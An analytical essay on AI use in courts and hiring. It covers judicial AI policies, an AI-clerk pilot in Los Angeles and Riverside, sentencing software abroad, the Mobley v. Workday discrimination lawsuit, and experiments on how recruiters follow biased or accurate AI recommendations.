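The office's advice, which it called temporary, is that people who use AI, or approve its use, remain accountable for the work. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, Rodriguez told Law360 in *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

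New York went further in October 2025 with an interim policy that covers all judges and court staff, as Ballard explains in *A Code of Artificial Conduct*. It applies to their use of essentially every device the courts own, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. California requires its courts to adopt a policy before they use generative AI. The National Center for State Courts, a research and consulting organisation, knows of no state that requires judges to have training in generative AI.

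The duty to verify everything is sensible, since nobody knows how often these tools are wrong. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* gives the same advice on the ground that no known tool had fully solved the problem of invented content by February 2025. But verifying everything takes a lot of time. Looking up 30 citations might take an afternoon, and checking whether a summary has left out a party's best argument means reading everything it summarizes, so a busy judge will probably check the citations and trust the summary.

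Judges may also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, since disclosing it can draw a warning from a higher court. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit commented on a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a case on Texas election law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the panel warned that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", although it wasn't certain that he had used AI in the case under appeal.

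### An AI clerk in Los Angeles and Riverside

Neals's intern and Wingate's clerk used general consumer products, but two large Californian courts are testing a product built for judges. It comes from Learned Hand, a company named after the American judge, and combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (CalMatters, 2026) describes the pilot, largely from documents CalMatters obtained.

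Los Angeles has a contract worth about $314,000. Six judges there and their research attorneys use the tool for research, to summarise motions and to help draft tentative rulings, which a judge can still change. Riverside has a $10,000 agreement, and seven attorneys in civil and probate cases there use the tool mainly for research memos. Riverside says it does not use it to draft tentative rulings.

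Both courts have so far used the tool only in civil and probate cases, but the Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test it in criminal and family cases. The plan covers criminal motions to exclude evidence from a trial and requests for relief from convicted people. Riverside officials suggested that the company focus on criminal matters with the most paperwork, such as parole revocations and challenges to death sentences.

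Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, argues that every judge needs an AI clerk because courts can't hire fast enough to clear their backlogs. He doesn't claim that his product is free of bias, but he told CalMatters that "we can test it", which he counts as its advantage over humans. This is the best argument for the tool, because a court could run the same motion through it a hundred times with only the defendant's name changed, which it can't do with a judge.

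But the company has not published the results of its tests. Los Angeles plans to evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks, but has not explained in detail what evidence it would require before using the tool in criminal cases. A judge there who relies on a draft is therefore trusting the company's claims or her own experience with the tool.

The parties may not know that the court has used the tool on their case. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who edits one paragraph of an AI draft need not disclose that AI wrote the rest. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the tests. A Los Angeles spokesperson said that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows live cases. Old motions are a good place to start because testing on them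 can't harm anyone and the court can compare the tool's draft with the judge's decision, though someone must still decide which was right when they differ.

The sharpest dispute concerns California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. A judge who attended a court luncheon in March told CalMatters that the leaders of the criminal branch had described how the tool could draft tentative decisions on these petitions. The judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Klapper and the court's executive officer denied any plan to use the tool this way, but a spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits such use.

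The studies of risk scores ease this fear only slightly. Judges often overrode a number or a ticked box, but rejecting a finished draft takes more effort because the judge has to write another one. Prisoners also file these petitions themselves, and the court appoints a lawyer only if a petition seems to have merit. Lawyers found the mistakes in New Jersey and Mississippi, but if a draft wrongly described a prisoner's petition as baseless, there might be no lawyer to notice.

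### Sentencing software in Malaysia and China

None of these American courts has said that it lets a language model propose a sentence. Courts in Malaysia and China have used software to propose sentences for years, though most of that software does not use a language model.

In 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began testing a program that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape. It looks for patterns in sentences from 2014 to 2019 and applies them to the recorded facts of the new case. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that judges followed the recommendation in about a third of cases, as Reuters reported in 2022. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating circumstances, and others gave heavier ones to deter offenders. The judiciary described the recommendations as a guide and left the sentence to the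 judge.

Judges who reject two-thirds of the software's recommendations are clearly not deferring to it, but the rejection rate doesn't show whether they were right. Virginia's tool predicted new convictions, which researchers could later count. The Malaysian program estimates what earlier judges would have done, so a judge who departs from its estimate may be correcting a habit of excessive punishment or may just be inconsistent.

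AI systems in Chinese courts find similar past cases, suggest a sentence and warn the judge if her draft departs from those cases. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may assist judges but never decide for them, and that the judge remains responsible for the judgment. Earlier that year, however, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that judges had to consult the system in every case and explain in writing why they rejected its advice. If so, accepting the advice is easier even for a judge who doubts it, because only rejecting it requires extra paperwork.

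### Giving a model and judges the same case

In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested how a language model would decide a case from an earlier experiment with real judges. In that experiment, 31 US federal judges heard a fictional appeal in a war crimes case. Its researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges even though it was legally irrelevant, while precedent had no clear effect.

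Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and got the opposite result. The model followed precedent, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. Prompts that encouraged it to decide more like a human judge did not change this.

The model did better by the usual standard for appeal judges. But the comparison covered only one case and a small group of judges. The model was also given the relevant precedent, so it didn't have to search for one, as ChatGPT tried and failed to do in New Jersey. Posner himself told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with a technology known to hallucinate.

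Other tests make it doubtful that language models are immune to sympathy in general. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found an elevated "virtuous victim effect" in the models it tested, a tendency to see people as more moral because someone had wronged them. The models were modestly less biased than humans in some other ways. However, the results differed significantly between models and between runs, and some models occasionally refused to answer. In Dane County's bail cases, Llama 3 was harsher than the judge. A court that adopts an "AI judge" because GPT-4o followed precedent would need to repeat the test with the model it uses, and again each time the vendor replaces that model.

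## The lawsuit by job applicants against Workday

A judge who relies on a risk score or a chatbot still has to sign the decision, but rejected job applicants often can't find out whether a person decided to reject them. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, a California company, and that every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. No court has found that they do. The judge in the case is still deciding which applicants may sue together, and her rulings so far mostly concern whether the claims could be true.

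### From upload to rejection

Mobley's applications usually began on a site such as LinkedIn, where a link took him to a Workday page on the employer's website. He created an account and uploaded his résumé or typed in his details, according to the allegations summarised in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test.

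Screening software first parses the résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. If it misses a skill, every later step treats the applicant as lacking it. The software may then apply minimum requirements set by the employer. A typical requirement is a certain licence, and applicants without it can be sent a rejection email before anyone has read their application.

The lawsuit challenges three Workday features: Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and shows the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also return "pending" or "unable to score". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy. Fetch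 searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest for current openings. Customers choose whether to switch these features on.

None of the three has to reject anyone. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software marks 40 of them "strong". A recruiter starts with those and finds the eight people she needs to interview after 30 files. The other 370 applicants get the same email, though nobody has opened their applications, and the vendor can truthfully say that its software rejected nobody. Experiments have measured how often recruiters depart from such recommendations, but a recruiter can't override the label on a file she never opens. With Fetch, a past applicant whom the software passes over may not even learn about the vacancy.

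### What Amazon's tool learned from old résumés

The best-known example of biased screening software is an experimental tool that Amazon built and later abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool gave applicants one to five stars and that engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for these terms but couldn't be sure that the model would not penalize others. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

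A model can learn such a preference without anyone programming it. Suppose a company has hired 100 of 1,000 male applicants and 5 of 100 female applicants. The word "women's" appears almost only on women's résumés, so in the records, résumés containing it have a 5% hiring rate, compared with 10% for men's résumés. A model trained to predict past hiring will give the word a negative weight, whatever caused the original difference. Deleting applicants' gender from the data doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining words still carry some of the same information.

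Mobley's résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically black men's college, so a model could infer his race and approximate age. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case, found this plausible. She also cited Amazon's experience as one reason his account of the cause was plausible.

Amazon's experience shows that this can happen, but it isn't evidence that it happened at Workday. Workday describes Candidate Skills Match as comparing two lists of skills, and a tool that does this need not imitate past hiring. But the applicants allege that all three features rely on historical hiring data, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the American law firm Duane Morris.

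### An email at 1:30 in the morning

Mobley is a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* quotes his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, in which he recalled thinking "This is a bot" when a rejection arrived at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend. In a similar incident described in the court papers, he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50. He also says that Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched those of the contract job he was already doing there.

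He first complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, in June 2021. The agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued three months later, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

A rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that no person read the application that night, but much weaker evidence that a Workday model scored it, because an employer's own yes/no filter can trigger rejection emails at any hour.

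The 100 rejections are harder to assess because their likelihood depends heavily on how often similar applications get past screening. If 2% do, someone who sends 100 has about a 13% chance of failing every time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If 5% do, the chance is only 0.6%. These figures assume that each result is independent, but a weakness in Mobley's résumé would count against him at every employer.

Lin nevertheless treated the rejections as significant. She wrote that Workday was the "common denominator" among jobs in many industries, and that being rejected by so many employers was more telling than being rejected repeatedly by one. That was enough for the case to continue, because at this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true.

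### The vendor as the employer's agent

Mobley first had to show that American discrimination law applied to Workday. In January 2024 Lin dismissed his original complaint because he had not shown that the company was an "employment agency". Law and the Workplace (2024), a legal blog, explains that Mobley added two theories a month later, one of them that Workday was an "agent" of the employers.

The main federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. On 12 July 2024 Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions, such as hiring, to it. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had done so, since its software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" ("dispositioning" is recruiters'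 jargon for deciding what happens to an application).

Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An employer's use of an email service to send rejections does not make the email company an agent either.

The clearest case for the theory is a hypothetical Lin put to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, but the employers who use it don't. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. So if vendors were not liable as agents, apparently nobody would be. Lin wrote that this "is the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address."

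She also cited a 1982 decision that held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men than for women. She thought that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

But Mobley's own case differs from the hypothetical. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted this result. That left disparate impact, the claim that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer can be liable for that without knowing what its software does, so Mobley could in principle have sued the employers one by one. For him, the agent theory is mainly a practical help, because it lets him bring a single case over the tool rather than a separate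 one for each of the 100 jobs.

### A collective of more than 15,000

One large case also makes the statistical evidence much stronger. A company's software might mark 20 of 50 younger applicants as "strong" or "good", but only 15 of 50 older ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten, so an older applicant could prove little against that employer. If 100 companies using the same tool showed the same pattern, the totals would be 2,000 of 5,000 and 1,500 of 5,000, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

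On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. Under the age discrimination law, a group claim is a "collective", which people must choose to join. This one is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations".

Workday replied that it does not recommend or screen out applicants, so nobody could belong to such a group. Lin disagreed. She wrote that even if the software could not reject anyone automatically, a person with a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match might count as having been denied a recommendation. She left open whether a "fair" or "good" score would count too. The question is awkward for both sides because the software produces a score and each customer decides how high it must be.

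Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the invitation might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that if Mobley had plausibly alleged widespread discrimination, its scale was no reason to withhold the invitation. She stressed that her decision was preliminary. The test was close to asking whether the claim was plausible, and Workday could ask her to break up the collective after both sides had gathered evidence.

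Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by Mobley's lawyers. More than 15,000 joined. An outside administrator was to compare the employers they named with a list of Workday customers that had switched on AI features. That check can show that a person applied to a company using the software, but not that the software scored that person's application.

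### Who has the evidence

In May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over two kinds of evidence that the applicants needed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her ruling in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The first was the data from Workday's bias tests. Beeler held that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and the tests were meant to provide legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but she ruled that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

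The second was the applicant records held by Workday's customers. Beeler found that Workday did not control these records because it had no right to obtain them on demand. But when the applicants demanded data from outside organisations, some told them to ask Workday for it. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together.

This is close to an accountability gap. Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions, and those customers are not defendants. An employer challenged about a single rejection can say the software ranked the applicant low. The applicant sees neither the ranking nor what the recruiter did with it. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* cites surveys showing that more than 80% of American employers use such tools, yet few people have sued. Experts think one reason is that many applicants don't know when employers use them.

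Privilege does have a purpose here, because a company that had to give every test result to its opponents might decide not to test. But Maatman and his co-authors, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise their readers to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers so that it stays confidential. Workday says publicly that it tests its products "rigorously". An employer deciding whether to rely on those products needs the results, and so does an applicant who thinks the products treated him unfairly.

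The applicants did better on other points. Beeler ordered Workday to hand over demographic records of its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the applicants proceed under California's discrimination law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. The applicants therefore don't first have to prove that a particular employer broke the law.

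Lin also let another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, proceed with a claim that such software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, a reason unrelated to whether it was true.

### Workday's reply

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for their claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class action, unlike the age collective, can cover people who did not sign up. The plaintiffs argued that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic, as Hoff (2026) reported for Law360.

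Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026). Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024, after the rejections in Mobley's original complaint. Workday also says that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

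These are serious objections to treating all the applicants alike. Pooling results from 100 employers makes sense if the same tool worked the same way at each. If ten employers configured it in a way that disadvantages older people and ninety did not, the pooled figures might still show a large gap, but it would be unclear whether Workday or those ten employers had caused it. When Lin said in 2025 that differences between employers did not defeat a claim about a common system, she had not yet seen evidence about how uniform the system was across employers.

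Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It points out that the plaintiffs themselves describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

If that is right, it weakens the inference that Lin drew in 2024. The jobs may have had Workday in common, but at most of these employers it apparently supplied an application form and a database without the challenged AI. The comparison doesn't show that the features were harmless, though. Most applications fail at both kinds of employer. If the features cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 3% to 2%, someone who sent 100 applications to each kind would expect three interviews from employers without the features and two from employers with them. That difference is too small to detect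 from a few people's experience.

Detecting it would require comparing success rates by age with the features on and off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages, and offered no opinion on what caused the outcomes. This is a real weakness in their case. But Workday's customers hold the records, so we can infer little from the missing analysis about whether older applicants did worse.

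Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could sue individually, but few could afford to do so over a job they didn't get.

### What the agent theory would leave open

Workday told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that it designs its tools around human oversight. Someone at the employer can open any file and ignore its score. But in the example of 400 applicants, the recruiter did not use that power on 370 of the files, so it did not help those applicants.

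If the agent theory prevails, a vendor could no longer escape liability simply because someone at the employer could overrule its software. But an employer that writes its own filter would still be solely responsible for it, since Lin's spreadsheet comparison covers that case. Many tools fall between a spreadsheet and a hiring model. If older applicants do worse after an employer sets Spotlight to favour certain experience, a court would have to separate the effect of the setting from that of the model.

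The theory's reach is also uncertain. Lin is one trial judge, and she ruled before any trial. She noted that the appeals court above her had not addressed whether outside companies can be liable in this way. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but in 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact claims, so applicants now depend largely on private lawsuits.

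Discrimination law also has little to do with whether a tool works. Software that ranked applicants at random would be useless to an employer and unfair to good candidates, but it would treat old and young alike. Evidence that a tool picks better workers normally matters only after plaintiffs have shown a disparity, when the defendant can try to justify it. The published rulings therefore contain almost no information about whether applicants with a "strong" match do the job better than those with a "fair" one, which an employer would need to know before it could rationally rely on the label.

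### A different route in the Eightfold case

Another lawsuit seeks to let applicants see the scores themselves. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software rates how well people fit a job, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Congress passed this law in 1970 to deal with firms that compile reports on people for lenders and employers. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give the person a copy and a chance to dispute it. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's assessments are such reports. Eightfold disputes this and says it uses information that applicants share or its customers provide.

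To win on this theory, the applicants have to persuade a court that a law written for credit files and background checks also covers a score calculated for a single vacancy. They don't have to prove discrimination or collect data from hundreds of employers. A victory would help an applicant whose file wrongly says that he lacks a required qualification, because he could correct it before the employer turned him down. It would be less useful to someone with an accurate file but a low score, who might, like Eric Loomis with his COMPAS score, see the score but not the weights behind it.

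## Experiments on recruiters who see AI recommendations

Workday argues in its defence that its customers' staff make the hiring decisions. How much that protects applicants depends on what recruiters do with the recommendations they see. Researchers can test this more easily in hiring than in court, because they can invent applicants, build a tool with a known flaw and count the recruiters' choices. Employers' records also show how long the people they hired stayed, which a laboratory experiment can't.

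The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people followed a racially biased tool's recommendations almost exactly. At 15 companies, the managers who most often overruled a useful job test made worse hires.

### How language models rank résumés

Some screening software uses a language model to turn the job description and each résumé into a long list of numbers (an embedding). Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can rank résumés by how closely their numbers match the job description's. Unlike Amazon's abandoned tool, an embedding model can become biased without hiring records, because it learns associations from general text, and a name on a résumé can shift the numbers.

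Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three open models in this way. The models favoured résumés with white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*. Black men did worst, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) also stress in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. The tests are about two years old, and they are weak evidence of whether a particular commercial product has the same bias today.

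Models may also develop biases that didn't come from their training data. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a hiring simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, in which language models formed new stereotypes as they filled 40 positions. If that also happens in real hiring, removing prejudices from the training data won't be enough to prevent bias.

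A screening system can be unreliable without favouring any group. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) examines whether the same applications still advance when an employer switches to a system in which one AI agent evaluates applications for the employer and another argues for the candidate. Two systems might each advance 50 of 400 applicants but have only 30 of those applicants in common. A recruiter who sees only one list cannot tell that the other system would have chosen 20 different applicants.

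### Choosing candidates with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people pass on an AI tool's bias. They recruited participants online in the United States and analysed the choices of 528. They paid each participant $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, regardless of how well they chose.

Each participant read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to pick three people to interview. All the candidates were men. Two were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic, and a separate group of raters had judged the work histories of these four to be about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates were in the majority.

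Participants made their first choice without advice. They then made three more with recommendations from a simulated AI. A neutral tool recommended one white and one non-white candidate. A moderately biased tool favoured white candidates about as often as the three open models did, or favoured the other group equally often. A severely biased tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or sales engineer, the results were:

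| Advice | Tool favoured white candidates | Participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

The pattern for low-status jobs was similar. People resisted the AI's recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then they mostly followed them.

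This is strong evidence that a human reviewer doesn't remove a tool's bias. It is weaker evidence of carelessness, because the four serious candidates were equally good, so accepting the advice would not have given the employer worse candidates. The bias was also almost impossible to see from a single list, because a fair tool that picked two of the four at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time. Someone would have to compare many lists to find the pattern, which an individual recruiter rarely does.

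The experiment also can't show whether people would catch an obvious mistake, because the tool never recommended the unqualified candidate. Participants chose him anyway in 345 of 2,300 trials, which the researchers excluded. That suggests some participants were barely reading. Professional recruiters with a reputation to protect might do better, though they too work quickly.

#### What reduced the effect

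Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. People's speed in this sorting task is meant to show how readily they link a racial group with high status. Taking the test first shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at best. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, which suggests that any benefit came from being reminded of stereotypes.

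Hiring experience and familiarity with AI made no detectable difference, but participants' opinions of the advice did. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4% when a severely biased tool followed the usual stereotypes (white candidates for high-status jobs, others for low-status ones), but by 49% when an equally biased tool reversed them. Perhaps people guard against a prejudice they recognise and miss an unfamiliar one. A recruiter who says that she ignores the software may still be influenced by it.

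### Better tools and less checking

For the experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then a researcher at Harvard Business School, hired 181 professional recruiters as freelancers. They earned an average of $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability.

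He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had measured people's numeracy. He therefore had a correct answer for every applicant, which most hiring studies lack.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters got either no AI or one of three tools. One tool was right about 75% of the time, another about 85%, and the third always gave the correct answer. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their tool was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which they reviewed with the tool. The results come from the other 32 applications.

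| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| "Bad AI" | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| "Good AI" | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Correct answers | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a large and clear difference. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better only on a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, and that result was borderline statistically significant.

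#### Why good average accuracy can weaken checking

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains why someone might sensibly check a good tool less. In the model, a recruiter can spend an amount of time and effort, *C*, to find out for certain whether an applicant is good enough. Otherwise she follows the tool. Checking is worth it only if the tool's chance of being wrong about this applicant is greater than *C*.

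The tool gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how precise the tool is. If half of all applicants are good enough, the chance that this one is good enough is

*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.7 and the recruiter considers the effort of checking to be worth a fifth of a correct decision, so *C* is 0.2. With a tool of precision 2, the applicant has a 70% chance of being good enough. The 30% risk of error exceeds 20%, so she checks and gets the answer right. With precision 3, the chance rises to about 84%. The risk is now only 16%, so she accepts the recommendation without checking and is sometimes wrong, which makes her decisions about such applicants less accurate than they were with the less precise tool.

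She hasn't made a mistake by her own standards, because she values the saved effort more than the lost accuracy. Her employer may not, and the rejected applicant gains nothing from her saved effort.

Practice can strengthen the effect. If errors are independent, a tool that is right 85% of the time has a 27% chance of making no mistakes in eight practice applications, compared with 10% for the weaker tool. Many users of a good tool have therefore seen few of its mistakes. They also can't tell from its average accuracy which application it will get wrong next.

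#### Were the recruiters asleep?

The title's suggestion that recruiters fell asleep does not fit the results well. In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist and blogger Jason Collins (2024) points out that recruiters would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation from the better tool. They scored about 74% because they overrode some recommendations, and their wrong overrides outnumbered their right ones by about 11 in every 100 applications.

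Dell'Acqua reports that their decisions matched the better tool's about 74% of the time. That implies roughly 26 overrides per 100 applications, of which only about eight were right. (The same sum for the weaker tool gives 47 overrides that caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes. This is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time unaided, so the agreement figures need some caution.)

Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one, and for this task he seems to be right. But Dell'Acqua told the recruiters to ignore everything except mathematical ability, which recruiters filling real vacancies are seldom told to do. That instruction removed most of the reasons a recruiter might have for disagreeing with a tool.

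Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the tools in different words as well as different numbers, saying that one performed "very well" and the other "well", so it's unclear whether the words or the numbers mattered. He is more confident about the results on time and effort. The weaker tool made recruiters work harder, but those with the better tool spent about as long per application as those with none, so these results don't show that good AI makes people lazier than usual.

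Recruiters who were given the correct answers still rejected about 15% of them, although Dell'Acqua had told them that the tool was right more than 99% of the time. Experienced recruiters gained 11 points from those answers, compared with 17 for inexperienced recruiters, but outperformed them with the weaker tool. Confidence in one's own judgement seems to help when the tool is poor and hurt when it is excellent, and adjusting that confidence to suit the tool would take unusual self-control.

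### Managers who overruled a job test

The best evidence that following a tool can be rational comes from a study of ordinary employers that predates chatbots. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. An outside firm supplied an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning. The firm had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance, and it used the results to label new applicants green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to consider the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred.

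These companies had serious trouble keeping staff. The median worker stayed 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. Workers with a green score stayed 12 days longer than those with a yellow score, who stayed 18 days longer than those with a red one. The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed substantially longer.

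They then counted overrides, recording an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. The data covered about 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began.

A manager may have a good reason to make an exception, such as an interview in which an applicant the test rated yellow seemed unusually keen. If managers mostly made exceptions for reasons like that, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues found that these managers' hires left sooner, even after accounting for applicants' scores. They conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistaken beliefs.

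This resembles the finding that most judges in one American city lowered accuracy when they overrode a bail algorithm. The result for managers is an average, so some may still have had a talent for spotting good people with poor scores.

Nobody assigned managers at random to follow the test or ignore it, and the data don't record job offers. Suppose a manager offers jobs to ten green applicants, four decline, and she hires four yellow ones instead. She has followed the test, but the data show four exceptions. This problem could be serious if the workplace is unpleasant, because good applicants would turn down the job and the people who accepted would soon leave. The workplace, rather than her judgement, would then explain both the exceptions and the short stays. Hoffman and colleagues try several ways of limiting this problem, but a randomised trial would have been more convincing.

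The researchers found no sign that exceptions led to higher output, which might have been a reason for managers to accept shorter stays. They had output data, measured as tasks completed per hour, for about a quarter of those hired.

### An AI interviewer with a human decision-maker

A recent experiment used AI to interview applicants instead. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, puts the number who were eligible and randomised at 67,056.

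The voice agent, called Anna, told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer. The AI collected information but made no hiring recommendations.

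In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants got an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be employed there a month later. Recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

Lower standards are probably not why recruiters made more offers to people interviewed by the AI. Among everyone who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to last a month, whereas lower standards would probably have made both less likely. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the productivity of the workers hired did not decline.

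They think the AI got more useful information out of applicants because its interviews were more consistent. It covered more topics on average, although the share of interviews that counted as comprehensive rose only from 39% to 42%. But about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

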